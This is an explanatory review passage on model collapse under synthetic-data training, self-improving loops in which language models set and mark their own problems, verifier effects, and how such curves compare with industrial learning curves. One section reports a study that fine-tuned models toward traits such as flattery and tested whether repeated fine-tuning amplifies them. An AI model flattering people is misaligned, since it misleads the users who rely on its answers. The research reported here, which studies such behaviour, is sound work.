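On the web, a model may train on text from many other models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first one's output. Real data and models that no longer change count as stable sources. A model with a path back to a stable source does not degrade without limit, however many rounds of training follow, unless it also learns from a model that has no such path.

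One of their examples shows why the second condition matters. A model trains only on its own output, so its error grows without limit. A second model trains on equal amounts of output from the first and from a stable model. In the bell-curve case, averaging halves the first model's error, so a quarter of its squared error passes to the second. That quarter also grows without limit, so the second model collapses too.

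### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Several of these results seem to contradict one another. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. The definitions fall roughly into three groups.

- The model gets worse at predicting real data. Some papers require a catastrophic loss, some any loss at all, and some a loss that grows without limit.
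- The output changes shape. Its variance shrinks to zero, distinct kinds of data vanish or blend together, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that were never in the real data.
- More data helps less than the usual scaling laws predict.

Wu and colleagues instead count a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. The table applies some of these definitions to the bell-curve example with a known variance, after 20 generations.

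| Definition | Data replaced | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in error | Collapse (0.01 to 0.20) | Collapse (0.010 to 0.016) |
| Error grows without limit | Collapse | No collapse |
| Much worse than the same amount of real data | Collapse (0.20 against 0.01) | Collapse (0.016 against 0.0005) |
| Variance shrinks to zero | No collapse | No collapse |

So the same experiment can count as collapse or as avoiding it, as with the face generator whose error doubled and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues saw model collapse, because they counted any loss of quality as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that keeping the data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

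Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the meaning of "collapse" can shift within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues, for example, define collapse as the loss of rare cases and the blending of distinct kinds of data. But in their proof about bell curves, the error grows without limit because the curve's centre drifts away from its original position. The variance collapses too, but its contribution to the error stays bounded.

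Xie and Hu report in their review that collapse is inevitable without real data. This holds when each model in a chain trains only on a fixed-size batch of the previous model's output. It does not hold when the batches grow steadily, as in the work of Xu and colleagues, if collapse means that error grows without limit. Xie and Hu also report that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, which is true under the strictest definitions. They add that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. That view is too strong as a general statement, because fresh real data bring Turgeman and Tirer's estimates back to the truth, although a model's own output cannot restore lost information.

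### Repeated fine-tuning

The statistician's estimate carried over only what was in the data, but a model being fine-tuned (trained further) starts with what it learned from human text in pretraining. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repeated fine-tuning strengthens a model's tendencies. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

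Researchers first trained language models on a small set of examples that showed one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or cynicism about people. In each later cycle, they took the original model and fine-tuned it only on answers the previous cycle's model had written. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

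The traits mostly stayed constant or faded. With enough data, one persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing stronger. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. A small change in the setup could stop amplification. Superstitious optimism grew stronger with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. Models that amplified a trait also became less coherent, and one ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

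The results were different when Roe and colleagues trained on preferences between pairs of answers, always marking the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. When each cycle continued from the latest model, the trait grew reliably stronger, sometimes to an extreme. This is expected, because every cycle pushes the model further in the direction that separates it from the original. When each cycle started again from the original model, the trait grew in only one configuration and stopped growing after the second cycle.

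Restarting each cycle from the original model probably explains much of the stability. The original weights were trained on human text, which still influences every cycle even if the fine-tuning data contain none, so the set-up partly resembles keeping the real data. However, Roe and colleagues measured traits, not accuracy at mathematics or knowledge of rare facts, and their data sets were many orders of magnitude smaller than those used in pretraining.

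Scores for a trait or for average quality can miss a loss of variety. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring variety directly. It converts each generated text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and adds up the logarithms of the vectors' spread in each direction. If the spread in one direction falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the sum falls by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), even if every other direction is unchanged. An average of the spread over all directions could easily hide such a loss.

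Gu and colleagues fine-tuned language models recursively to imitate the loop and report that the measure tracks the shift towards degenerate output. It needs only the text, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model. But its results depend on the program that converts text into vectors, and it does not measure whether the text is correct, so a model that writes varied nonsense could score well.

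### Why a verifier changes the outcome

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model gets it right 60% of the time. If the model retrains only on its own unchecked answers, its success rate moves up or down at random each round, with no tendency in either direction, until the model always gives the same answer. That answer has a 60% chance of being right. Over many such questions, the average success rate stays at 60%, but the model ends up giving only one answer to each.

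With a check, the odds of a right answer change in a definite direction:

next odds = current odds × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted).

Without a check, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be kept for training, so the ratio in brackets is 1. If a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 10, and the success rate rises from 60% to 94% after one round of training and 99% after two. If it accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, the ratio is below 1 and training makes the model worse. This can happen when a model grades its own work. A verifier brings in information from outside the model, as fresh real data do. The statistician in the bell-curve example had no such source, so her estimates could only become less accurate.

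Experiments fit this account, though the comparison is loose. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of open language models, on mixtures of human examples and examples the models had written. They deliberately did not filter the models' examples. With up to 20% synthetic data, scores on five tests stayed within 3% of the scores of models trained only on human examples. Above 30%, scores fell by 8% to 15%, with the largest drop in mathematical reasoning.

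By contrast, the ReST-EM models of Zhong and colleagues, which trained on their own solutions after the incorrect ones were filtered out, gained almost 9 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test that Du and colleagues also used.

Besides the filter, the two studies differ in the models they used, and Du and colleagues' models wrote the problems as well as the solutions. A clean test would train the same model on the same generated solutions with and without the check. The unfiltered study is also weak evidence. Du and colleagues describe Shumailov's work as a study of image generation, overlooking its language models, and they report that a model's confidence becomes unreliable two to three generations before its accuracy drops, although none of their chains ran for more than three generations.

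A verifier protects correctness much better than variety. It scores all right answers the same, so the mix of right answers can still drift or narrow, and a model can lose one of two valid methods the same way an unchecked model loses one of two answers. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who counted fewer solution methods after reinforcement learning. So a loop can collapse, by some of the eight definitions, while its pass rate rises.

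### How closely the experiments resemble practice

The most alarming results come from discarding all earlier data at each generation, which companies don't do when they train large models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the data already on the internet remains available after a training run. Developers add new data to old, filter the mixture, and use more of it each time. Meta pretrained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third generation on 15 trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes keeping real human data in the training set as the standard protection.

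Training on all the accumulated data isn't quite realistic either, because developers usually use only a selection. Dey and Donoho simulated this by training each generation on a fixed-size random sample from the growing pool. Over 100 generations, the error seemed to settle above the π²/6 limit, but they could not tell whether it was still rising slowly.

In a simple model of repeated copying, the number of generations before total collapse, when only one kind of output remains, is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with the quadrillion or so tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare facts can disappear much sooner. In the copying example above, most facts that appeared once were gone after five generations, and more data about common subjects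 would not have saved them.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect large models that pretrain on web text to suffer a catastrophic or unlimited loss of quality. They expect some rare data to disappear, but do not know how much or how fast. Language models have improved a great deal since this critique appeared in March 2025, while more generated text has appeared online. This supports the forecast about quality, but the improvement also came from more compute, better filtering and training with verifiers, so it does not show that the generated text was harmless. It also does not test the forecast about rare data, since average benchmark scores measure little of what a model knows about rare facts.

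## Can a system keep improving by setting its own problems?

A language model can write its own problems and improve by solving them, but in most published experiments the gains last only a few rounds. The weak point seems to be grading, because the new problems come without known answers, and a model that grades its own work tends to reinforce whichever answer it already gives most often.

Researchers have models set their own problems because a model learns little from problems it already solves every time, so a fixed set gradually becomes less useful. Self-play in games avoids this limit because the opponent improves along with the player, and the rules determine who won.

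The equivalent for language models is to have one copy propose problems and another solve them. Jürgen Schmidhuber explored a similar pair of programs in the early 2000s, in which one invented questions for the other. For this to work, the proposer has to find problems of the right difficulty, and something has to check the answers.

### Letting Python mark the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used computer programs as the problems, so that running the program gives the answer. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python computes the output. As solver, it then faces one of three tasks:

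- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output
- write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs

Python also checks the solver's answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

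The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem solved once in ten attempts gives a reward of 0.9. This favours the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve.

The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model for programming. The average gives equal weight to human-written programming and maths tests.

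| Weights | Average before | Average after | Gain in programming | Gain in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0% | 40.7% | 3.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 7 billion | 40.2% | 50.4% | 5.0 points | 15.2 points |
| 14 billion | 40.1% | 53.3% | 3.6 points | 22.8 points |

Larger models gained more, but only in maths. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest appeared to have levelled off.

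The 7-billion-weight model scored higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which reached 48.6% after training on 57,000 maths problems. But the models in the table had not been trained to follow instructions beforehand. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, its average rose from 39.8% to 46.8%, almost the same as the 46.7% scored by Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore have produced some of the same gain.

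Training the proposer also mattered less than the comparison with self-play suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general-purpose model still reached 45.4%. Its proposals could improve even then, because both roles share the same weights. Hiding earlier problems from the proposer lowered the average more, to 43.8%, perhaps because the new problems became less varied.

### Letting the model mark itself

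Most subjects have no tool that can check answers the way running Python code can. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks a model's answers against each other. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes maths problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct.

The Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |share of answers that match the most common one − 1/2|,

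minus a penalty for writing problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, whereas the proposer in *Absolute Zero* earns more the rarer success is.

| Share of attempts that succeed or agree | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward in *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
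| 100% | 0 | 0 |

After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on these problems to give its most common answer to each, and the next round begins. The table gives average scores on maths tests for three Qwen3 models.

| Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
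| 0.6 billion | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

All three models made most of their gain in the first round, and the largest model's score was the last to fall. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse that a larger model delays but does not prevent. That is a strong claim to base on four rounds, since every model finished 4 to 8 points above its starting score and the middle-sized one recovered part of its loss in round 4.

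Huang and colleagues also tested a Challenger that never trained. It produced about a third of the gain that a trained Challenger did with the 4-billion-weight model, and about two-thirds with an 8-billion-weight one. Training the Challenger therefore helped both models, but by quite different amounts.

### Why a majority vote needs a competent model

A small example shows how self-marking can fail. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one with probability p. It makes three attempts and takes the majority answer as correct. The majority is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are, which has probability

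p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, the majority vote's pass rate is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. Suppose retraining moves the model's pass rate up or down to match the majority vote's, and the next round starts from there.

| Starting pass rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% |

Every row uses the same procedure, which moves a model toward the right answer if it starts above 50% and toward the wrong one if it starts below. More votes per problem would only speed up the movement in either direction.

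When a problem has only two possible answers, a model must be right more than 50% of the time for a vote over many attempts to favor the right one. With more possible answers, the right one just has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven wrong answers, it gives each of those only 10% of the time, so the vote would nearly always pick the right answer. The vote tends to fail on problems where the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

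A model's average pass rate can hide this. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 60% on two-thirds of its problems and 40% on the rest. Its average could rise every round, from 53% to 63% after four rounds, while its pass rate on the second group falls to 10%. The average can never rise above 67%, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer was right at the start. Only learning that carries over from one problem to another could raise this ceiling.

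The example also shows a problem with how *R-Zero* rewards its Challenger. The reward is highest for problems on which half the Solver's answers agree. If the other half share a single wrong answer, a majority vote is no better than a coin toss at picking the right one. The most useful training problems can therefore be the ones the model marks least reliably. When Python checks the answers instead, a problem can be hard and still be marked reliably.

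This may contribute to the late decline, though the scores alone aren't proof. Discarding problems with little agreement seems to help. Without the filter, the 4-billion-weight model scored 47.4% instead of 49.1% in maths and 26.7% instead of 31.2% on general reasoning tests.

### Later versions

Several later systems change who sets the problems or what the solver can use. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the *R-Zero* loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. *Agent0* (2025) lets the solver use tools, though the marking scheme still comes from ten of the model's own responses. *J-Zero* (2026) combines the roles of challenger, solver and judge.

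*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions by searching for information. The solver's performance peaked within about 50 training steps, whether it had 3 or 7 billion weights. The results of a second round depended on the model's size, and further rounds added little or nothing. *R-Zero* showed a similar pattern of quick early gains and few useful rounds.

### When programs vote

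*UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger kind of vote. The model writes a programming problem, about 100 tests for it and 128 candidate solutions. The system runs every solution and groups those that pass and fail the same tests. It takes a solution from the largest group as training data, after dropping programs that often fail to run.

The method assumes that correct programs all behave alike, while faulty ones fail in different ways. If two faulty programs had a 50% chance of matching on each test, and the tests were independent, they would match on all of ten tests about once in a thousand cases. But the tests are not independent when several programs are based on the same misreading of the problem. The same model also wrote the tests, so running the programs shows what they do but doesn't prove that they solve the problem.

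The researchers ran six rounds with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The models had already trained on an initial set of examples before the first round. The researchers report ten scores per round, and the table gives their plain average.

| Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.2% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
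| 14 billion | 50.9% | 52.5% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 51.6% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| 32 billion | 54.4% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 55.9% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

The smallest model performed best after the sixth round, with a gain of 8.1 points. The medium-sized model peaked after the fifth, with a gain of 2.9 points, and the largest after the fourth, with a gain of 1.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models benefit more from practice because they have more knowledge that they use inconsistently.

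The shrinking gains are clearer than the pattern in which round scores best. The smallest model peaked in the last round, so it might have kept improving with more rounds. Scores also move up and down by a point or more between rounds, which is enough to change which round scores best. All ten of the smallest model's scores are the same in round 2 as in round 4, which may be an error in the published table.

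In *Absolute Zero*, by contrast, larger models gained more. The results may differ because of what the tests measured. The larger models' extra gains came from maths, in which the 14-billion-weight model started at only 20.2%. Its programming gain was about the same as the smallest model's. Neither study supports a general rule about model size.

### Training the judge

Another option for a model that grades answers badly is to train it to grade better. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, in which the same model writes answers and judges them, with the aim of improving at both. Zhao and colleagues object that such learned judges are unreliable on reasoning problems.

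In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained only the judge, a Llama model with 11 billion weights that reads images and text. Its task was to choose the better of two answers about an image. For open-ended questions, the model wrote a description and then a copy with deliberate errors, such as a wrong colour or number, so the better version was known in advance. For short-answer questions, it answered each question 16 times, and the system paired the most common answer with a different one.

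The judge then compared each pair in both orders. The system kept the judge's reasoning only if the judge preferred the intended answer both times, then trained the judge on that reasoning. The table gives the judge's accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 38.3% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 49.9% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 53.9% |

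Averaged over both benchmarks, scores rose most in the first round, by about 4.5 points, although on VL-RewardBench they rose just as much in the second. The final scores look less impressive given that each item is a choice between two answers, so guessing should score about 50%. Accuracy on safety questions rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, and Lin and colleagues note that they created no harmful content for the judge to practise on.

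Lin and colleagues also replaced the majority answers with known correct ones. Surprisingly, the judge did better with majority answers, by about 9% in relative terms on the two categories they compared. One reason is that majority voting left more pairs to train on, but a smaller advantage remained when both versions had the same amount of data. They suspect that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, and that correct labels don't filter out these cases.

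### How close self-marking comes to correct labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They gave models problems without answers or outside help, then measured how much less the models learned than they would have with an answer key.

Their problems were Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both are knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would be false, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Every puzzle has one solution, and each extra person doubles the number of combinations to consider, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

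The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. Each model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution was labelled right if at least 60% of the verdicts were "right", and wrong if at least 60% were "wrong". Training then made the solutions labelled right more probable relative to those labelled wrong. In a second method, the model criticised and revised its solutions, then trained on the revisions that changed the verdict from "wrong" to "right".

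| Model (billions of weights) | Start | Self-marking | Self-criticism and revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The largest Gemma model did nearly as well as it did when trained with correct labels, while the smallest learned almost nothing. The self-marking column somewhat favors the Gemma models, because it shows their results with the best of four cut-offs for the verdicts. With the other three, the smallest model ended below its starting score.

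Qi and colleagues had the models judge 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The 1-billion-weight model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished right from wrong. The 4-billion-weight model did only slightly better, accepting 26 right and 21 wrong solutions. After one round of training it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong, so it had become better at judging solutions as well as at solving problems. Revision can also introduce errors. In a sample of 100 solutions, one round of revision by this model corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones but spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones.

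Qi and colleagues estimate that a model must start at about 30% or higher on these puzzles for self-marking to work. A minimum below 50% fits the majority-vote example, because a puzzle with several people has many possible wrong answers. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from Gemma models that started at 8%, 31% and 48%.

Each further round brought a smaller gain. The 4-billion-weight model rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. The third-round figure is again the best of four cut-offs. With the cut-off used in the earlier rounds, the score fell slightly, to 42.5%. The table shows how far the model's practice on small puzzles carried over to larger ones.

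| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One self-marked round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% |
| Three self-marked rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% |
| One self-marked round, then one with correct labels | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% |

Self-marking nearly doubled the pass rate on the largest puzzles, but a single round with correct labels then added more than the two extra self-marked rounds had. When the second round moved on to puzzles with four or five people, the overall score rose to 44.8% with self-marking and 53.3% with correct labels. The 53.3% was the same whether the first round had used correct labels or the model's own. Self-marking may therefore be a way to begin training without correct labels, even if later rounds need them.

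Training hardly changed the share of puzzles the 4-billion-weight model could solve. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds in which it marked its own answers. The loop made right answers more frequent on puzzles the model could already sometimes solve. Cheng and colleagues found much the same for most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

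Self-marking helped less outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 samples from a collection of reasoning problems, some with no answer that a program could check, the same model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Doubling the training data to 40,000 samples added little, and scores fell on two of the tests. Qi and colleagues think the model could not tell sound reasoning from plausible mistakes on open-ended problems, but they say the mix of problems may also have contributed.

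Qi and colleagues also tested the *Absolute Zero* models, which had learned with Python checking their answers. The general-purpose model solved 5.1% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles and 84.0% of GSM8K, compared with 18.1% and 90.2% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned model of the same size. They caution that the comparison is not controlled, because the *Absolute Zero* models started without instruction tuning. Still, the skills learned from self-written programs did not carry over to every kind of reasoning.

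## Do these curves follow the same law as industrial learning curves?

Only the curves for game-playing networks clearly do. The playing strength of the best networks rises by a roughly constant factor each time training compute doubles, just as unit cost falls by a constant factor with each doubling of output under Wright's law. A curve follows the law if it is a straight line on a log-log graph over several doublings of cumulative experience. The pass rates of language models don't meet this test, because they either level off or have been measured over too few doublings.

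| Curve | Horizontal axis | Measure | Form | Ceiling | Doublings covered | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Hex networks | Training compute | Elo | Constant gain per doubling | Perfect play | At least 10 on the 9×9 board | Yes, as playing strength |
| Best Connect Four and Pentago networks | Training compute | Elo | Constant gain per doubling | Perfect play | Roughly 10 | Yes, as playing strength |
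| Starpilot and Craftax networks | Training compute | Elo from compared scores | Constant gain per doubling | Not reached | 13 | Mostly, with a possible slowdown at the end |
| KataGo's 19-day run | Training time | Elo | Roughly constant gain per doubling | Not reached | Under 5 | Unclear, because the network and hardware changed |
| Lean prover trained in rounds | Rounds | Pass rate | Constant gain per doubling | 100% | 3 | Too short to tell |
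| Reinforcement learning on a language model | GPU-hours | Pass rate | S-curve | About 65% in the longest run | 6 | No |
| Self-taught reasoning | Rounds | Pass rate | Shrinking gains, sometimes a fall | Varies | Under 3 | Too short to tell |
| Self-set problems, self-marked | Rounds | Pass rate | Early gain, then flat or falling | Varies | Under 3 | Too short to tell |
| Copying without a check | Generations | Error | Steady rise if each generation replaces the data | None | 4 to 7 | No, the model gets worse |

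Two of the doubling counts are estimates. In Hex, each step up in board size roughly doubles the compute at which networks start to beat random play, but multiplies the compute for perfect play by seven. The ratio between the two therefore more than triples with each step, and reaches over ten doublings by the 9×9 board. Neumann and Gros trained Connect Four and Pentago networks that spanned several orders of magnitude in size. Since the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.62, even two orders of magnitude in size correspond to about ten doublings of compute.

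The rows with three doublings or fewer can't support any law. The gains from ReST-EM, for example, were 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points in successive rounds, so each was about 40% of the one before. That pattern fits an exponential approach to a limit, but with only three noisy numbers it could also be chance.

### Ten doublings

The table shows three curves over ten doublings of experience, a 1,024-fold increase: unit cost on an 80% industrial curve, playing strength with the Connect Four exponent of 0.55, and a pass rate that starts at the midpoint of the S-curve with B = 1.

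| Doublings | Experience or compute | Unit cost | Playing strength | Elo gained | S-curve: share of total gain made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 1.5 | 66 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 51 | 3.1 | 199 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 6.7 | 331 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 45 | 662 | 99.9% |

The factory's unit cost falls to about 11% of its starting value, as Boeing's labour per B-17 did between 1941 and 1944. The player becomes about 45 times as strong, a gain of about 660 Elo points. The language model ends below its ceiling by no more than 0.1% of its total gain.

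The last five of the ten doublings use 97% of the compute. They cut the factory's cost by two-thirds and make the player almost seven times as strong, but they add only 3% of the language model's total gain. The language model would approach its ceiling even faster with B above 1, and Khatri and colleagues fitted values between 1.09 and 2.44 to their large runs. With the 1.70 they fitted to their longest run, the gap to the ceiling after ten doublings would be less than 0.001% of the total gain.

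Returns diminish in all three columns, in the sense that each doubling takes as much as all the experience before it. In Connect Four, the first 66 Elo points took one extra unit of compute and the last 66 took 512.

Playing strength has no unit cost, but the odds of losing to a fixed opponent are a close equivalent. These odds equal the opponent's strength divided by the player's. For Connect Four networks, each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by 2^(−0.55), or 0.68, which corresponds to a 68% industrial learning curve. The same conversion gives a 77% curve for Oware, from a rough exponent of 0.37, and a 42% curve for Hex, from an exponent of 1.25. All three are steeper than the 80% curve of aircraft assembly.

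### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The same Connect Four results follow different curves depending on the measure. Ratings rise by a constant amount per doubling, playing strength follows a power law, and the win rate against a fixed opponent approaches a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two developers whose compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other, and ask whether a lasting gap opens between their systems. The answer depends on the measure, and on any bounded one, such as a win rate or a pass rate, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. They call such measures "meek" and those on which a gap persists "mighty".

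Suppose two developers each start with a player exactly as strong as some fixed opponent. One multiplies its compute by ten every year and the other doubles it. The exponent is 0.55.

| Year | Faster developer's win rate | Slower developer's win rate | Gap in win rate | Gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 59% | 19 points | 154 |
| 3 | 98% | 76% | 22 points | 461 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 87% | 13 points | 769 |
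| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2 points | 1,538 |

The gap in win rate against the fixed opponent grows, then closes, while the gap in Elo grows every year. After ten years, someone who only needs to beat that opponent would hardly notice the difference, but in a match between the two players, the faster developer's player would win nearly every game. The gap in an unbounded measure can also close, but only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

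Language model tests usually report pass rates, which cannot exceed 100%, but there are also related measures with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model has an even chance of finishing. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and the model fails each with probability 1%. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If the failure rate falls to 0.5%, that length doubles to 138 steps, although the success rate per step has risen only from 99% to 99.5%.

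In language models, the failure rate is the natural quantity to test against Wright's law. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving it takes about 90 times as much pretraining compute, based on the known effect of that compute on how well a model predicts text. That is about six and a half doublings, so each doubling removes roughly 10% of failures. The estimate assumes that mistakes on separate tokens are independent, which is doubtful when a model misunderstands a question.

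AlphaProof's results on past Olympiad problems look similar when plotted as failure rates. The failure rate fell from 66.8% to 41.7% as compute per problem rose 360,000-fold. Each doubling removed a fairly steady 2% to 3% of the remaining failures, which would be a 97% or 98% curve in industrial terms. The results are close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over 18 doublings. But there are only four points, the method changed from search to training between the second and third, and the axis is compute spent on each problem rather than cumulative experience.

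Measuring failures instead of passes does not remove a real ceiling. In the longest run of Khatri and colleagues, the pass rate approached about 65%, so the failure rate would stay near 35% however long training continued. They also fitted a power law that levels off at a ceiling, the form researchers use for pretraining. It predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 74% when the fit started at 5,000 hours. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

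Khatri and colleagues' curves still become straight lines on logarithmic axes if the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come is plotted against compute. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as a power law of compute. With B = 1.70, each doubling of compute cuts the gap to 31% of its previous size, a much faster decline than on an 80% curve. But measuring this gap requires first estimating the ceiling, and any curve with this S-shape would give a straight line on this plot, so the straight line does not meet the test for Wright's law.

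### Experience made by machines

A factory gains experience by building things that people buy, so its next doubling of experience has to wait for demand. A self-play system can generate games as fast as its owner will pay for computing, but it still has to keep doubling its experience to improve at a steady rate. If it generates games at a constant rate and its first doubling takes a day, the tenth takes 512 days. Industrial costs have fallen steadily each year mostly because output grew exponentially, and AI developers likewise need exponentially growing compute to sustain steady improvement.

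A factory's sales also cover the cost of its experience, while the developer of a self-play system earns nothing from the training games. And as the factory learns, each later unit takes less labour. On an 80% curve, the total labour for n planes grows roughly as n^0.68, so doubling the number of planes multiplies the total labour by only 1.6.

In self-play, each position takes more compute as the player improves, because the best networks at larger compute budgets are bigger. If compute per position is proportional to network size, the number of positions a frontier network trains on grows only as compute to the power 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. Doubling the positions then takes about six times as much compute. Neumann and Gros found that a larger network also learns more from the same data, so the extra experience is more productive. Dividing 0.55 by 0.38 gives an exponent of about 1.45, so each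 doubling of positions makes the player about 2.7 times as strong.

Wright's law concerns cumulative output, a measure of experience, but most AI curves show compute, which is closer to spending. The comparison therefore depends partly on which of the two the horizontal axis shows.

| Curve | Per doubling of experience | Per doubling of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 80% industrial curve, unit cost | falls by 20% | falls by 28% |
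| Connect Four, odds of losing to a fixed opponent | fall by 63% | fall by 32% |

The spending figures are very close, but probably by coincidence, since the exponents for other games differ so much. The comparison also assumes that the prices of labour and compute stay constant.

### Redesign, limits and forgetting

A firm can change its tools, layout and product over time, but the learning method stays fixed within a training run. Industrial curves therefore include improvements that the game frontiers leave out, because those experiments varied little besides network size and training length.

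A fairer comparison with industrial learning curves would use a series of systems that includes changes of method. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the compute, a reduction equivalent to almost six doublings. But such gains arrive irregularly and depend on researchers' ideas, so nobody has fitted a curve to them across several doublings of experience.

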